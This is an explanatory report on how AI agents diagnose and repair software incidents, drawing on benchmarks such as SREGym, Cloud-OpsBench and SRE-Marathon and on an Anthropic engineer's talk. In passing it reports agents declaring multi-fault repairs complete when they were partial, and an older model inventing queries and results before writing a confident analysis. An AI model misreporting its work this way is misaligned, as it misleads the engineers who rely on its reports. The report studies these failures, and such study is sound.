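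Agents also make this mistake without injected noise. In one SREGym problem, the front end of an online shop lacks a setting it needs to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another service, which had a low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing system. Both agents had found real anomalies that did not cause the failure.

In another problem, a service crashes because someone has set an invalid password on the database it depends on. Agents often decided that the service had run out of memory. Yet they had seen a basic network check reach the database while the service's own connection failed, which fits a login problem much better. In one run, the agent listed the password command several times as a possible cause and still chose memory as the cause.

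On the 13 new kinds of failure, Claude Code diagnosed 20 of 39 runs correctly with noise and 15 of 39 without it. There is no obvious reason noise would help, so the difference is probably due to chance, and it shows how uncertain any score for such a small group is.

### What self-checking recovers

Agents in SREGym submit a diagnosis, then attempt a repair without being told whether the diagnosis was right. The repair succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one.

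In some of Clark and colleagues' runs, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a usual remedy that happened to work, without understanding the cause. In others, it noticed that the failure persisted after its repair, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Stratus, which can undo a failed repair, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one when it ran on Sonnet 4.6 in the quiet system.

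With noise, Stratus with Sonnet averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those runs fell from 62% to 44%. It often ran out of time. It lost 17 points on repair, the largest drop in the comparison, which makes it an exception to the researchers' conclusion that repair holds up better than diagnosis under noise. The other three pairings fit that conclusion.

This kind of self-checking also requires write access, so an engineer with a read-only agent has to rely on a diagnosis closer to the agent's first one.

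### The strongest models of late 2026

SREGym's published results predate the newest models. Fu and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 3,000 runs. Thirteen of their 20 tasks take place in a workplace chat service they built to resemble Slack, six in a business management system and one in an online shop. The agent has an hour and limited permissions. To pass, it must leave the service healthy under continued traffic, make a repair that survives a restart or a return of the trigger, and change nothing outside the permitted scope.

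Across all effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The test has only 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Astra's 59% extends from 43% to 74%, so the test can't establish which model is better. The paper also reports its best single result inconsistently, as 64.3% in one place, 65% in another and 60% in a chart, but this discrepancy matters little given such a wide interval.

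These pass rates probably understate how often the models found the cause. Fu and colleagues compared each agent's actions with a reference repair. The agent carried out the entire repair in 55% of runs, which would be difficult without locating the faults, but only 59% of those runs passed. In the rest, the agent usually stopped before the service had recovered or later broke a safety rule. About a third of all failed runs included the complete repair.

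On tasks with several planted faults, the agent carried out only part of the repair in a third of runs, and in most of those runs it declared the work complete.

Results also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5 passed 87% of runs on a task in which sending chat messages becomes very slow and then storage slows down too, while Astra passed none. On another task, in which messages fail during a compliance window, Astra passed 87% of runs and Opus 5.5 passed 20%. A company whose incidents resemble one of these tasks would learn little from the averages. Astra's estimated chance of passing the same task three times in a row averages 41%.

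More reasoning effort improved results only slightly. For the eight models with the same five effort settings, the combined pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

### Many faults at once

SRE-Marathon tests how an agent handles overlapping incidents. Tian and colleagues plant about 60 faults in an hour, at an increasing rate, with about six active at a time and up to eleven at the peak. The agent gets no description of any incident. Every two minutes it receives the full alert history and has 110 seconds to work, and it can keep notes for the next turn. In one of the three applications, 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

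An agent can earn up to three points for each fault: one for linking it to the right alerts, one for locating it and one for repairing it. A later point counts only if the agent has earned the earlier ones. The total becomes a score out of 100, which is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation.

Keep-agent, in which ordinary rules group the alerts and a model proposes causes and repairs once per turn, had the best score, 41.3. A plain runbook that uses no language model scored 33.5, and only one of the 18 combinations of method and model beat it. The researchers wrote both the runbook's rules and the alerts it responds to, which may have helped it. But the agents that chose all their own queries located few of the faults, 5% to 7% for Claude Code and 4% to 14% for Codex, depending on the model.

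Both agents diagnosed at least 70% of SREGym's failures in the quiet system, so the drop looks large, but overlapping faults are only one possible reason for it. Tian and colleagues also used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and accepted only exact answers. Claude Code took nearly five minutes on average to diagnose a SREGym failure, far longer than one turn in their test. In a more direct comparison, a ReAct agent scored 38.9 with five faults per run, 34.8 with ten and 25.4 with about 60, though those runs also differed in other ways, including how often the agent got a turn.

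No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. This figure is weaker evidence about real incidents than it seems, because the test removes each fault after four to twelve minutes and gives no credit for later repairs. The shop's engineer rolled back 13 minutes after errors began to climb, which ended the incident but would have earned no credit on this test.

### Comparisons with engineers

A score of 60% or 70% is hard to judge without knowing how engineers would do on the same evidence. Szandała (2025), in *AIOps for Reliability*, compared engineers with models that are now obsolete. He caused eight kinds of failure in a small online shop, which produced 50 alerts. For each alert, three models and a team of reliability engineers received five minutes of metrics, but no logs, traces or list of deployments, and had to name the cause in one sentence.

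| | Without a list of causes | With a list of eight causes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 44% | 60% |

The engineers did best, but without a list of the eight possible causes, they beat Gemini by only two alerts out of 50. All scores improved with the list, which no one has in a real incident. The engineers were better at telling a slow network from heavy traffic. They checked how far the backup database lagged behind the main one, because a network fault increases that delay and extra customers don't.

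Six of the alerts came from a harmless surge in traffic, like the one the shop's promotional email caused. Without the list, the engineers recognised two of the six and the models none. With it, the engineers and all three models recognised four. The models could apparently interpret the numbers once someone had told them a surge was possible. Szandała suggests that a prompt about an "incident" leads a model to assume that something is broken.

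Szandała's percentages are a poor guide to what today's agents can do, because these agents can request the logs and deployments that his models never saw. The engineers faced the same limitation, and they would normally have looked further too. SREGym and Incident-Arena don't report how engineers perform on their tasks. Fu and colleagues cite a newer comparison on live databases, DBA-Bench, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. That test measures safe repair in one specialised field, so it doesn't establish a similar gap in diagnosis.

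### Do the scores carry over to production?

A benchmark score depends on the mix of failures its designers chose. In SREGym's quiet system, Claude Code diagnosed about 78% of the older and similar failures and 38.5% of the new kinds. Only 13 of the 90 problems are of the new kinds, so its overall score is still 72.6%. If half of a company's incidents were like those 13, the same success rates would give an overall score of about 58%. Clark and colleagues think the new kinds are arguably closer to real incidents, but they have no figures on how common such failures are in practice.

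Real systems are also larger. The biggest application in SREGym has 40 services, while companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands, so an agent would have far more possible causes to consider. SREGym's noise is also milder than in production because it leaves out slow deterioration and partial network failures. Planted faults help the agent too, because someone who knows the answer has checked that the fault produces visible symptoms. Tian and colleagues test their faults and reject any that cause neither enough errors nor a restart.

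Missing knowledge about the organisation can make a test either too easy or too hard. In a benchmark, the evidence needed is usually somewhere in the system, whereas an agent limited to the shop's telemetry would not learn of the promotional email. But a company can give its agent old incident reports, runbooks and notes on recent changes, which an agent in a benchmark may lack. Past incidents helped GPT-4 in the Microsoft study by Zhang and colleagues, so an agent in production might do better on repeat failures than its benchmark score suggests.

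A fairly small group of people builds these tests. Clark is a co-author of the original ITBench, and Tian worked on both SREGym and SRE-Marathon. Clark and colleagues note that the makers of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, reported SREGym scores when they released them. Once a score helps to sell a product, its makers have a reason to tune the product to the test. Clark and colleagues warn that a high score is not enough to show that an agent is safe to use in production.

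The Microsoft studies used real incidents, but incident owners rated the suggestions with hindsight. A field trial run by researchers with no stake in the product would provide stronger evidence. They would randomly assign incidents to engineers with and without the agent, and save each diagnosis before anyone knew the cause. They would also count false alarms and incidents where the agent gave no answer, and measure how long customers were affected. A company can collect some of this evidence itself by letting an agent investigate with read-only access, storing its first diagnosis and comparing it with the postmortem.

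## Does the model ask for the right data, too much or too little?

Agents sometimes ask for too much data and sometimes too little. In tests on planted failures, small models repeat queries, while stronger ones often name the right cause before gathering the evidence for it. The repeated queries waste the on-call engineer's time, and she has to check the poorly supported diagnoses herself. Most of the figures in this section come from test systems, and some come from question answering, planning or equipment repair rather than software incidents.

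### What makes a request useful

A request is useful if its answer could change which causes remain plausible. Suppose that early in the incident the shop's engineer considers three causes: the new deployment, with a probability of 0.5, an overloaded database (0.3) and a network fault (0.2). Suppose also that exactly one of them is right. Information theory measures her uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

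uncertainty = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits

One query takes 20 seconds and shows whether the deployment caused the incident. If it did, no uncertainty remains. If it didn't, the cause is either the database, with probability 0.6, or the network, with probability 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The two answers are equally likely, so on average the query removes 1.00 bit and leaves about 0.49 bits.

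A search of the network logs takes five minutes and shows whether the network is to blame. There is an 80% chance that it isn't, in which case the probabilities become 0.625 for the deployment and 0.375 for the database, leaving 0.95 bits of uncertainty. On average, the search leaves 0.76 bits and removes 0.72, or about 0.14 bits per minute. The quick query removes 3 bits per minute, so the engineer should start with it.

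Some requests remove no uncertainty. All three causes would make checkout time out, so another thousand timeout messages would not change their probabilities. The value of a request also depends on what the engineer already knows. Once she has ruled out the deployment, the five-minute search of the network logs would remove all of the remaining 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

Real queries rarely give a conclusive answer, and the engineer has to guess the probabilities. In the shop, a deployment, a promotion and an old cap caused the incident together, so treating the causes as mutually exclusive is a simplification. The calculation also leaves out what she will do with the answer. If she is going to roll back anyway, because a rollback is quick and the deployment is the most likely cause, she can leave the network question until later.

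Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, build this last point into a test made up of planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. They value a fact by how badly a plan could turn out if the planner didn't know it. In a task about blending sweets, two of the recorded ingredient prices are out of date. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so asking about it wouldn't improve the plan, whereas the true price of maltose changes the recipe. For an on-call engineer, the equivalent of the maltose price is a fact that would change the mitigation.

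### What over-requesting costs

Over-requesting means asking for data, access or answers that do not help decide between the remaining explanations. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on reducing unnecessary tool calls, describes how an agent may follow an irrelevant clue, keep confirming a fact after it has enough information, split one precise query into several, or repeat an earlier call exactly. An exact repeat can be useful in a live system, however. For example, an engineer who has just rolled back a deployment wants to check the error rate again.

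The most visible effects of unnecessary queries are delay and expense. Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026), a report by a company that sells monitoring software, describes 16 identical investigations of one incident by the same agent. Each took 13 to 31 queries and cost $0.56 to $1.26. These amounts are very small compared with the cost of an outage, but customers wait longer when an agent runs 18 extra queries.

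Every result also takes up space in the model's limited input, and extra material can make its answers worse, as it did when Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues filled GPT-4's prompt with past incidents.

Log queries can also expose sensitive data. Developers sometimes write customers' names, email addresses or access tokens into logs, deliberately or by mistake. When an agent fetches those lines, its software passes them to the model, which may run on another company's computers, and may store them in the record of the investigation. In the shop, a request for every checkout log line since 21:40 could return the details of thousands of customers. A count of errors by type would show the database timeouts without any customer's details. The tests described below do not measure this exposure, so an agent would lose no marks for fetching far more personal data than it needed.

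Questions to engineers have a drawback too, because they interrupt people who are already busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models human attention as a scarce resource that several agents share. It concludes that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention. If an agent can keep working after it asks, and can withdraw the question once it finds the answer itself, the best policy may be to ask more often. The paper recommends that companies running several agents for one person coordinate the agents' questions centrally.

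### Marking the investigation as well as the answer

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores both the data an agent asks for and its final diagnosis. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis can't show whether the agent asked for the right data. The 754 cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* cover 57 types of fault, including wrong passwords, full quotas and slow code. The faults affect two demonstration applications that run on Kubernetes: OnlineBoutique, a shop with 11 services, and TrainTicket, a booking system with 41.

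The researchers planted each fault in a live system and confirmed that it produced the expected symptoms. They then ran twelve diagnostic tools against the system and stored the answers, an average of 599 for each OnlineBoutique case and 1,708 for each TrainTicket case. The agent investigates this snapshot by choosing its own queries, as it would on a live system. The same query always returns the same answer, which makes comparisons between agents fairer than on a live system. As in other recorded tests, however, an agent can't change anything to test a hypothesis.

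Each case comes with an evidence graph. It lists the facts an investigation should establish, the queries that would reveal each fact, and which facts should be established before others. Most facts can come from several queries, so agents don't have to follow one set route. Two people with experience of running such systems reviewed every graph, and the team revised 9.4% of them.

One case involves OnlineBoutique's currency service. In Kubernetes, a service finds the running copies of its program by their labels. This service looks for copies with two labels, one giving the program's name and the other marking it as "production". The copies lack the production label, so the service has nowhere to send requests. The evidence graph contains four facts:

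- M1: the service's list of destinations is empty.
- M2: the service requires both labels.
- M3: the running copies lack the production label.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the labels that the service requires and the labels that the copies receive.

The evidence is complete when this formula is true:

M1 AND [M4 OR (M2 AND M3)]

The configuration file can replace M2 and M3 because it shows both sides of the mismatch. Wang and colleagues call complete evidence "evidence closure". They also score the coverage of partial evidence by averaging the scores of the parts in an AND and taking the highest score in an OR.

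Suppose an agent establishes M1 and M2 and correctly reports that the labels don't match. The part in round brackets scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. That is higher than the 0 for M4, so the square bracket also scores 0.5, and the whole formula scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The agent gets full marks for its diagnosis but only 0.75 for coverage, and it has not reached closure because it never looked at the labels on the running copies.

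Much the same happened in a real run. OnlineBoutique's shipping service was set to find copies labelled "shipping_service". The agent reported a mismatch, probably because the service had no destinations and the spelling looked odd. It was right, but it never looked up the copies' actual label, "shippingservice".

### Right answers with evidence missing

Wang and colleagues ran eleven models in the same ReAct loop, with a limit of 20 steps. On OnlineBoutique, the best was GLM-5.1, an open model, which named both the right component and the right fault in 78% of cases. On TrainTicket, the best was GPT-5, with 68%. The averages across all eleven models were 59% and 49%. Almost every model failed on TrainTicket's hardest cases, in which the researchers overloaded machines or slowed the network. GPT-5 diagnosed none of them, and the best model on these cases diagnosed 29%.

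GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. It was right in 68% of cases on each system, so 43% to 49% of its correct diagnoses lacked some of the evidence the graph required. It had complete evidence but gave a wrong diagnosis in only 3.9% and 1.5% of cases, respectively.

The researchers read 100 investigations in which one of three models had reached the right diagnosis without closure, to check whether the evidence graphs had omitted valid routes to the answer. Only 5 had established the cause by such a route. In 73, the agent found a revealing log message or event and stopped without tracing it back to its source. In the other 22, it guessed from evidence that fitted more than one cause.

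In two cases, the agent reached the correct diagnosis without checking all the relevant data. In TrainTicket, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw refused connections, tested that address and diagnosed a wrong port, but it never looked up the port the database was using, 3306. In OnlineBoutique, the response time of the product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent blamed a delay in the code but never opened the code, where a single instruction made the program wait three seconds.

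Whether such gaps matter depends on what the engineer does next. If a log message has made one cause nearly certain, another query reduces the uncertainty very little, and she could reasonably roll back a recent deployment without it. But she can't correct the port without knowing the right number, and a developer has to find the delay in the code before removing it. Wang and colleagues defend their strict standard on these grounds, though they accept that an agent can sometimes reach the right answer by elimination.

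Guessing is also easier in Cloud-OpsBench than in production, because agents receive a list of the permitted components and fault types. A few clues may be enough to pick the right entry. In Szandała's comparison, providing a list of causes raised every score.

Other agents investigate too little to support any diagnosis. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models fail at cloud diagnosis, describes runs in which the model spends much of its text speculating about the system's structure when it could have checked with an available tool. In an accidental run at Grafana Labs, an older model with no query tools invented queries and their results, then wrote a confident analysis based on them.

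### Small models repeat themselves, stronger ones stop early

The results for five of the models on OnlineBoutique show how differently they investigate. The step counts include submitting the diagnosis.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Complete evidence | Average steps | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 7.8 | About none |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 5.6 | About none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 9.5 | 1% |
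| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 14.2 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 19% | 15.8 | 45% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, ran the longest investigations, and 45% of its queries exactly repeated earlier ones. The repeats could not return anything new because the snapshot never changes. GPT-5 almost never repeated a query and made the fewest queries of the five models. It often stopped with a fact still missing, although 64% of its queries contributed to the required evidence. A limit on the number of queries might save time with Qwen3-8B, but it would not help GPT-5 find the missing evidence. For GPT-5, the decision to declare a cause established matters more, and the next section examines it.

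A model can also gather complete evidence and still give the wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B reached closure more often than GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique, but it made this error in 21.7% of cases. Querying the wrong target can also produce false evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port, saw it fail and treated the failure as a symptom of the incident.

The software around the model affects how thoroughly it investigates. With a limit of 50 diagnostic calls, GLM-5.1 reached closure in 68% of OnlineBoutique cases in the ReAct loop and 83% in the coding agent Codex. Accuracy rose less, from 81% to 86%, and each case used 2.3 times as many tokens. The share of calls that contributed to the required evidence fell from 57% to 39%. Some of the extra calls were probably unnecessary, but the longer investigations also found facts that the shorter ones missed.

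Using more tokens doesn't guarantee better results. On TrainTicket, GLM-5.1 used 361,000 tokens per case in the coding agent OpenCode and 205,000 in Codex, another coding agent. It was less accurate in OpenCode (63% against 67%) and reached closure less often (71% against 81%).

Wang and colleagues gave three models records of successful GPT-5 investigations of incidents with similar symptoms, with mixed results. On OnlineBoutique, average closure rose from 62% to 75% and accuracy from 70% to 79%. On TrainTicket, closure rose from 40% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 58% to 56%. Incidents with the same symptoms can have different causes, so a past investigation may lead an agent to the wrong checks.

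GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, request too much data when they diagnose incidents. The difference between small and strong models may have changed, particularly if newer models investigate for longer by default.

### When a source stops helping

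A monitoring tool can fail without an error message. If a log index is out of date, searches may still return text, but text unrelated to the incident. An agent should then look elsewhere. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents give up on such a source, using general-knowledge questions instead of incidents. Each question had ten paragraphs of reference text, two of which contained the necessary facts, and the agent had eight actions to search and answer. In some runs, the search tool returned paragraphs from other questions for all or part of the run.

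When asked after each search whether the result was useful, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgements in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth judgement, it was right on 114.

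An agent might also stop because it is running out of time. To separate this from a response to the evidence, the researchers compared runs at the same step. An agent that tracked its useless results would stop more often after an unbroken series of them than after a history that included a useful one. None of the four openly available general-purpose models did this without help.

Changing the instructions helped little. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly answered on the eighth. With a limit of sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth, made about twice as many calls to a failing source and were no more accurate. Of the five models told in writing to answer after five useless results, three followed the instruction only partly, and the other two answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the smaller models a running count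 of their own judgements didn't make them use it to decide when to stop either.

Taking the decision away from the model worked. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every action except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across six conditions, which included working, failing and recovering sources, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5, which needed less help, improved from 40% to 51% when the source failed throughout, but its gain across all six conditions was small enough to be due to chance.

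The rule would need changes before it could be used in an incident. A model can answer a general-knowledge question from memory, but not a question about what the shop deployed at 21:40, so forcing it to answer would produce a guess. In another experiment, which is closer to an incident, the agent also had a slower backup search tool, and the software disabled the main tool after five useless results. This made two of the smaller models switch tools in response to the evidence. An incident agent could switch from logs to traces in the same way, or hand the problem to the engineer.

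Five also isn't the right threshold for every source. Zhang and colleagues chose it for sources that recovered after at most three failures, and a source that takes longer might recover just after the agent stops querying it. An empty result can also be evidence. A crashed service writes no logs, and Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlook missing logs. A stopping rule shouldn't count their absence as a useless result.

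### Putting questions to a person

Some evidence isn't available through any tool. The shop's telemetry has no record of the promotional email, but a colleague in marketing could confirm it in a minute if the agent knew to ask.

In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built an agent that diagnoses a fault by interviewing the person who has it. They collected 303 forum discussions of mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults, and compared several methods on 100 of them. A language model played the person with the fault, and could use the information posted before the solution but not the solution itself.

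The agent divides its reasoning into three roles. The first conducts the interview and forms a diagnosis. The second keeps a weighted list of possible causes and adjusts the weights after every informative answer. The third looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause and turns it into a question. In the paper's example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the possible causes are a faulty pressure switch and a worn starting capacitor, a part that helps the motor begin to turn. The agent can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests the motor is getting power, which counts against the switch.

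The agent stops asking when any of these conditions is met:

- It has asked 20 questions.
- It can't find a useful question that it has not already asked.
- The interviewer and the keeper of the list agree on the cause, and no specific rival remains that the agent has yet to challenge with an informative question.

No level of confidence is enough to end the interview. If the person doesn't know the answer to a question, the weights don't change and the rival cause is not ruled out.

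On a scale where 100 means identifying both the right component and the right failure, the agent averaged 79.2. A version of the same model that reasoned and asked questions without this structure scored 72.8, and one that answered immediately scored 67.3. The 95% confidence intervals for 79.2 and 72.8 overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The agent asked 5.2 questions on average, but a simpler method that asked five scored 72.3, so the number of questions doesn't explain the gain.

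Marozzo and Liò also removed parts of the agent one at a time. The score fell to 74.0 without the search for contrary observations but only to 78.5 without the weight updates, so most of the benefit came from parts of the design other than the updates. The agent often listed the right cause but chose another. It would have scored 89.2 if it had always picked the best candidate on its list.

These results come from a simulated person, and Gemini 3.8 Flash acted as all three of investigator, respondent and marker. The researchers also asked ten technically trained people to try the agent on their own problems. The testers preferred it overall, but rated its time efficiency at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for an immediate answer. An engineer in the middle of an outage might care more about the delay than they did.

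Recent models are poor at choosing such questions without help. In the planning test by Tang and colleagues, a simulated coworker knew several facts that were missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all the tasks, it planned almost perfectly when it had every fact from the start, so its weakness was finding out what it needed to know.

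*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. Its models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions in total. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. These figures combine all the models, so they don't show how well Astra or Opus 5.5 chose its questions.

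The kind of mistake varies with the model and the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information from agents doing programming and database work. GPT models rarely asked for help, while Gemini asked broad or poorly targeted questions on the database tasks. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), models diagnosing robot faults mostly asked people to confirm or rule out a specific cause, usually the one they already favoured. They asked about the cause they were least sure of in at most 14% of cases. An incident agent with this habit might ask the shop's engineer whether the database was overloaded, when it would learn more by asking about unusual traffic or promotions.

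### Better evidence instead of more

An agent can have too much data and still lack the information it needs. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (root cause analysis) by giving an agent different sets of tools for the same 375 planted failures. With tools that returned only raw metrics, the model Qwen3.7-Plus ranked the right service first in 52.7% of cases. It did so in 82.8% of cases, using less than half as many tokens, when the tools ran established diagnostic methods and returned a list of suspects.

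The researchers then added tools that analysed the evidence in other ways, such as by detecting anomalies. The agent used 3.5 times as many tokens, and its accuracy fell to 78.2%. The diagnostic tools still returned the same top suspect in almost every case, but the agent abandoned a correct suspect in 9.3% of runs, up from 4.2%, sometimes because the extra analysis drew attention to a more conspicuous anomaly.

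More evidence sometimes helped. When Luo and colleagues added raw metrics to the diagnostic tools instead, the agent used them mostly to check the suspects, and accuracy rose slightly to 83.6%. The extra analysis also helped the agent identify the type of fault, raising accuracy from 45.6% to 48.6%. On one of the three applications, it raised accuracy in finding the service from 81.1% to 88.0%. A company would have to test a new source of evidence on its own systems to know whether it helps.

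Grafana Labs tested a system map that it sells as part of its monitoring product. Much like the map that guides IBM's EoG agent, it shows which services, machines and databases depend on one another and whether each is healthy. Grafana replayed one of its own incidents with Claude Opus 4.8, running the investigation 16 times with the map and 16 times with telemetry alone.

The incident began when a customer put long, almost unique pieces of text into a log field that Grafana indexes. The index outgrew the memory of the servers that held it, and they crashed and restarted about every 48 minutes. Searches became slow, which set off an alert three steps away from the cause. The customer's own searches had also become slow and computationally heavy, and this burst of heavy queries stood out most in the telemetry.

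With the map, the agent found the right cause in 15 of 16 runs. Without it, the agent succeeded once, and in 10 runs it blamed the heavy queries and concluded that there was nothing to fix. The map also reduced the median number of queries from 19 to 10, though the runs cost about the same. Two other models graded the answers without being told which runs had used the map. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from one incident, which the company chose because the map should help with it.

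The map made no real difference in a second incident, where the agent found the cause in 8 of 16 runs with it and 7 of 16 without it. The key evidence was a single log line naming a slow service. The map didn't include that line, and in the unsuccessful runs the agent missed it with or without the map.

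## Why does a model settle on a wrong cause and sound certain?

A model can go wrong at the end of an investigation in three ways. In the shop's incident, it might name the card processor, which had nothing to do with the failure. It might correctly name the new checkout version but have checked only the time of the release, which isn't enough evidence. Or it might name a cause when the logs are missing and nobody can tell yet what the cause was. All three can involve premature closure, which means declaring a cause established before the evidence establishes it. The on-call engineer can't easily tell these errors from a sound diagnosis, because the model writes every answer in much the same confident tone.

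### Claude on Anthropic's own incidents

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a London software conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie described using Claude to investigate failures of Claude. He is a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has unusually good access to the model and no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. But he is one engineer speaking from memory, and he gives no count of successes and failures.

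One success came on New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 began returning server errors. Palcuie had already written instructions for Claude on how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and a shared company file listed where to find the data. Claude pulled the last hour of errors and traced them to a fault in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests. Claude then searched for similar accounts and found roughly 4,000, created in the same period with the same email template, most of which had never sent a request. It concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report and never called in the team that deals with abuse.

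In another incident, programs were crashing in production. A colleague who had not yet trained for on-call work pointed Claude at the logs, and Claude found the file and line responsible before Palcuie had read two pages of them. In both incidents, the records contained a distinctive clue that Claude found faster than a person could.

It did much worse with a fault that Anthropic sees often. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token in a conversation, the servers compute numbers called keys and values, which they need again for every later token. They store these in a key-value cache, so they process the whole prompt only once, in a stage called prefill. If the servers lose the cache, they must suddenly repeat prefill for many prompts, and they don't have the computing power ready.

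Palcuie's graph of such an incident shows requests roughly doubling as errors appear, then both falling together. (The published transcript has "filter requests", probably a mishearing of "prefill requests".) Every time he asked Claude to explain the graph, it answered that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. Engineers can add the correction to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation again in situations nobody has written down. He also expects a new colleague to believe Claude. In an interview published by QCon London (2026), he writes that the model sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior".

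### Why the graph suggests a shortage of servers

Either a shortage of capacity or a lost cache can produce Palcuie's graph. In a shortage, more customers send prompts. When the servers lose the cache, they process old prompts again. In both cases, prefill work rises, the servers fall behind and requests fail. The graph shows only the prefill work and the errors, which both explanations predict equally well, so the model is left with whichever explanation seemed likelier beforehand. Claude may prefer the capacity explanation because accounts of websites failing under heavy traffic are common, though Palcuie didn't test this.

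Losing only part of the cache can double the work. Suppose customers send 1,000 prompts of equal length per minute. If the cache covers 90% of them, the servers process 100 in full. If coverage drops to 80%, they process 200, even with the same number of customers.

The measurements that distinguish the two explanations lie earlier in the sequence:

| Measurement | Demand has outgrown capacity | The servers have lost the cache |
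|---|---|---|
| Prefill work | Rises | Rises |
| Errors | Rise | Rise |
| Prompts arriving from customers | Rise before the errors | Stay level at first |
| Share of prompts the cache covers (hit rate) | Stays near normal at first | Falls before the errors |

Arrivals can rise after a cache failure too, because customers' software often resends failed requests. A real surge can also fill the cache's memory and push out stored prompts, which lowers the hit rate. An agent that compares only the totals for the hour could mistake one for the other, so it needs to check which measurement moved first.

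*Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how two versions of LiteLLM's software, which passes requests to language models, silently broke a related kind of cache for some users of Anthropic's coding agent. Customers who reported the problem saw hit rates fall from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending rise two- to threefold. A customer who looked only at spending could reasonably have concluded that its developers were using the agent more, but the drop in hit rate pointed to the cache.

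An agent could make the same mistake in the shop's incident by blaming the doubled orders. The useful measurement is database connections per order. The promotion alone would have left it at one, so two connections per order point to the new version.

The agents in SREGym also tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure, so this mistake is not limited to Claude or to capacity. Palcuie allows for the habit when he gives Claude a list of recent changes. If Claude responds that it has found the root cause, he treats the answer as a few possible causes that still need checking.

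### Filling a gap with a plausible story

When a model has little evidence, it can give a cause that sounds right but has little to do with the incident. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test in which models work from incident reports, attributes most errors to invention and faulty reasoning from sparse context. In one case, users could not upload files because someone had changed the configuration of a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model correctly named file uploads as the affected function but blamed a generic problem with the "backend service, API, or database", which would fit almost any failure of the upload page. The answer still scored well on the automatic measures, which reward shared wording.

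More detail doesn't make an answer more reliable. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes machines that became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. GPT-4 attributed the problem to outdated firmware, explained how it would conflict with the new system and recommended updating it. The real cause was a bug in how the operating system assigned processors to groups. An engineer reading GPT-4's explanation would have had no quick way to tell it was wrong.

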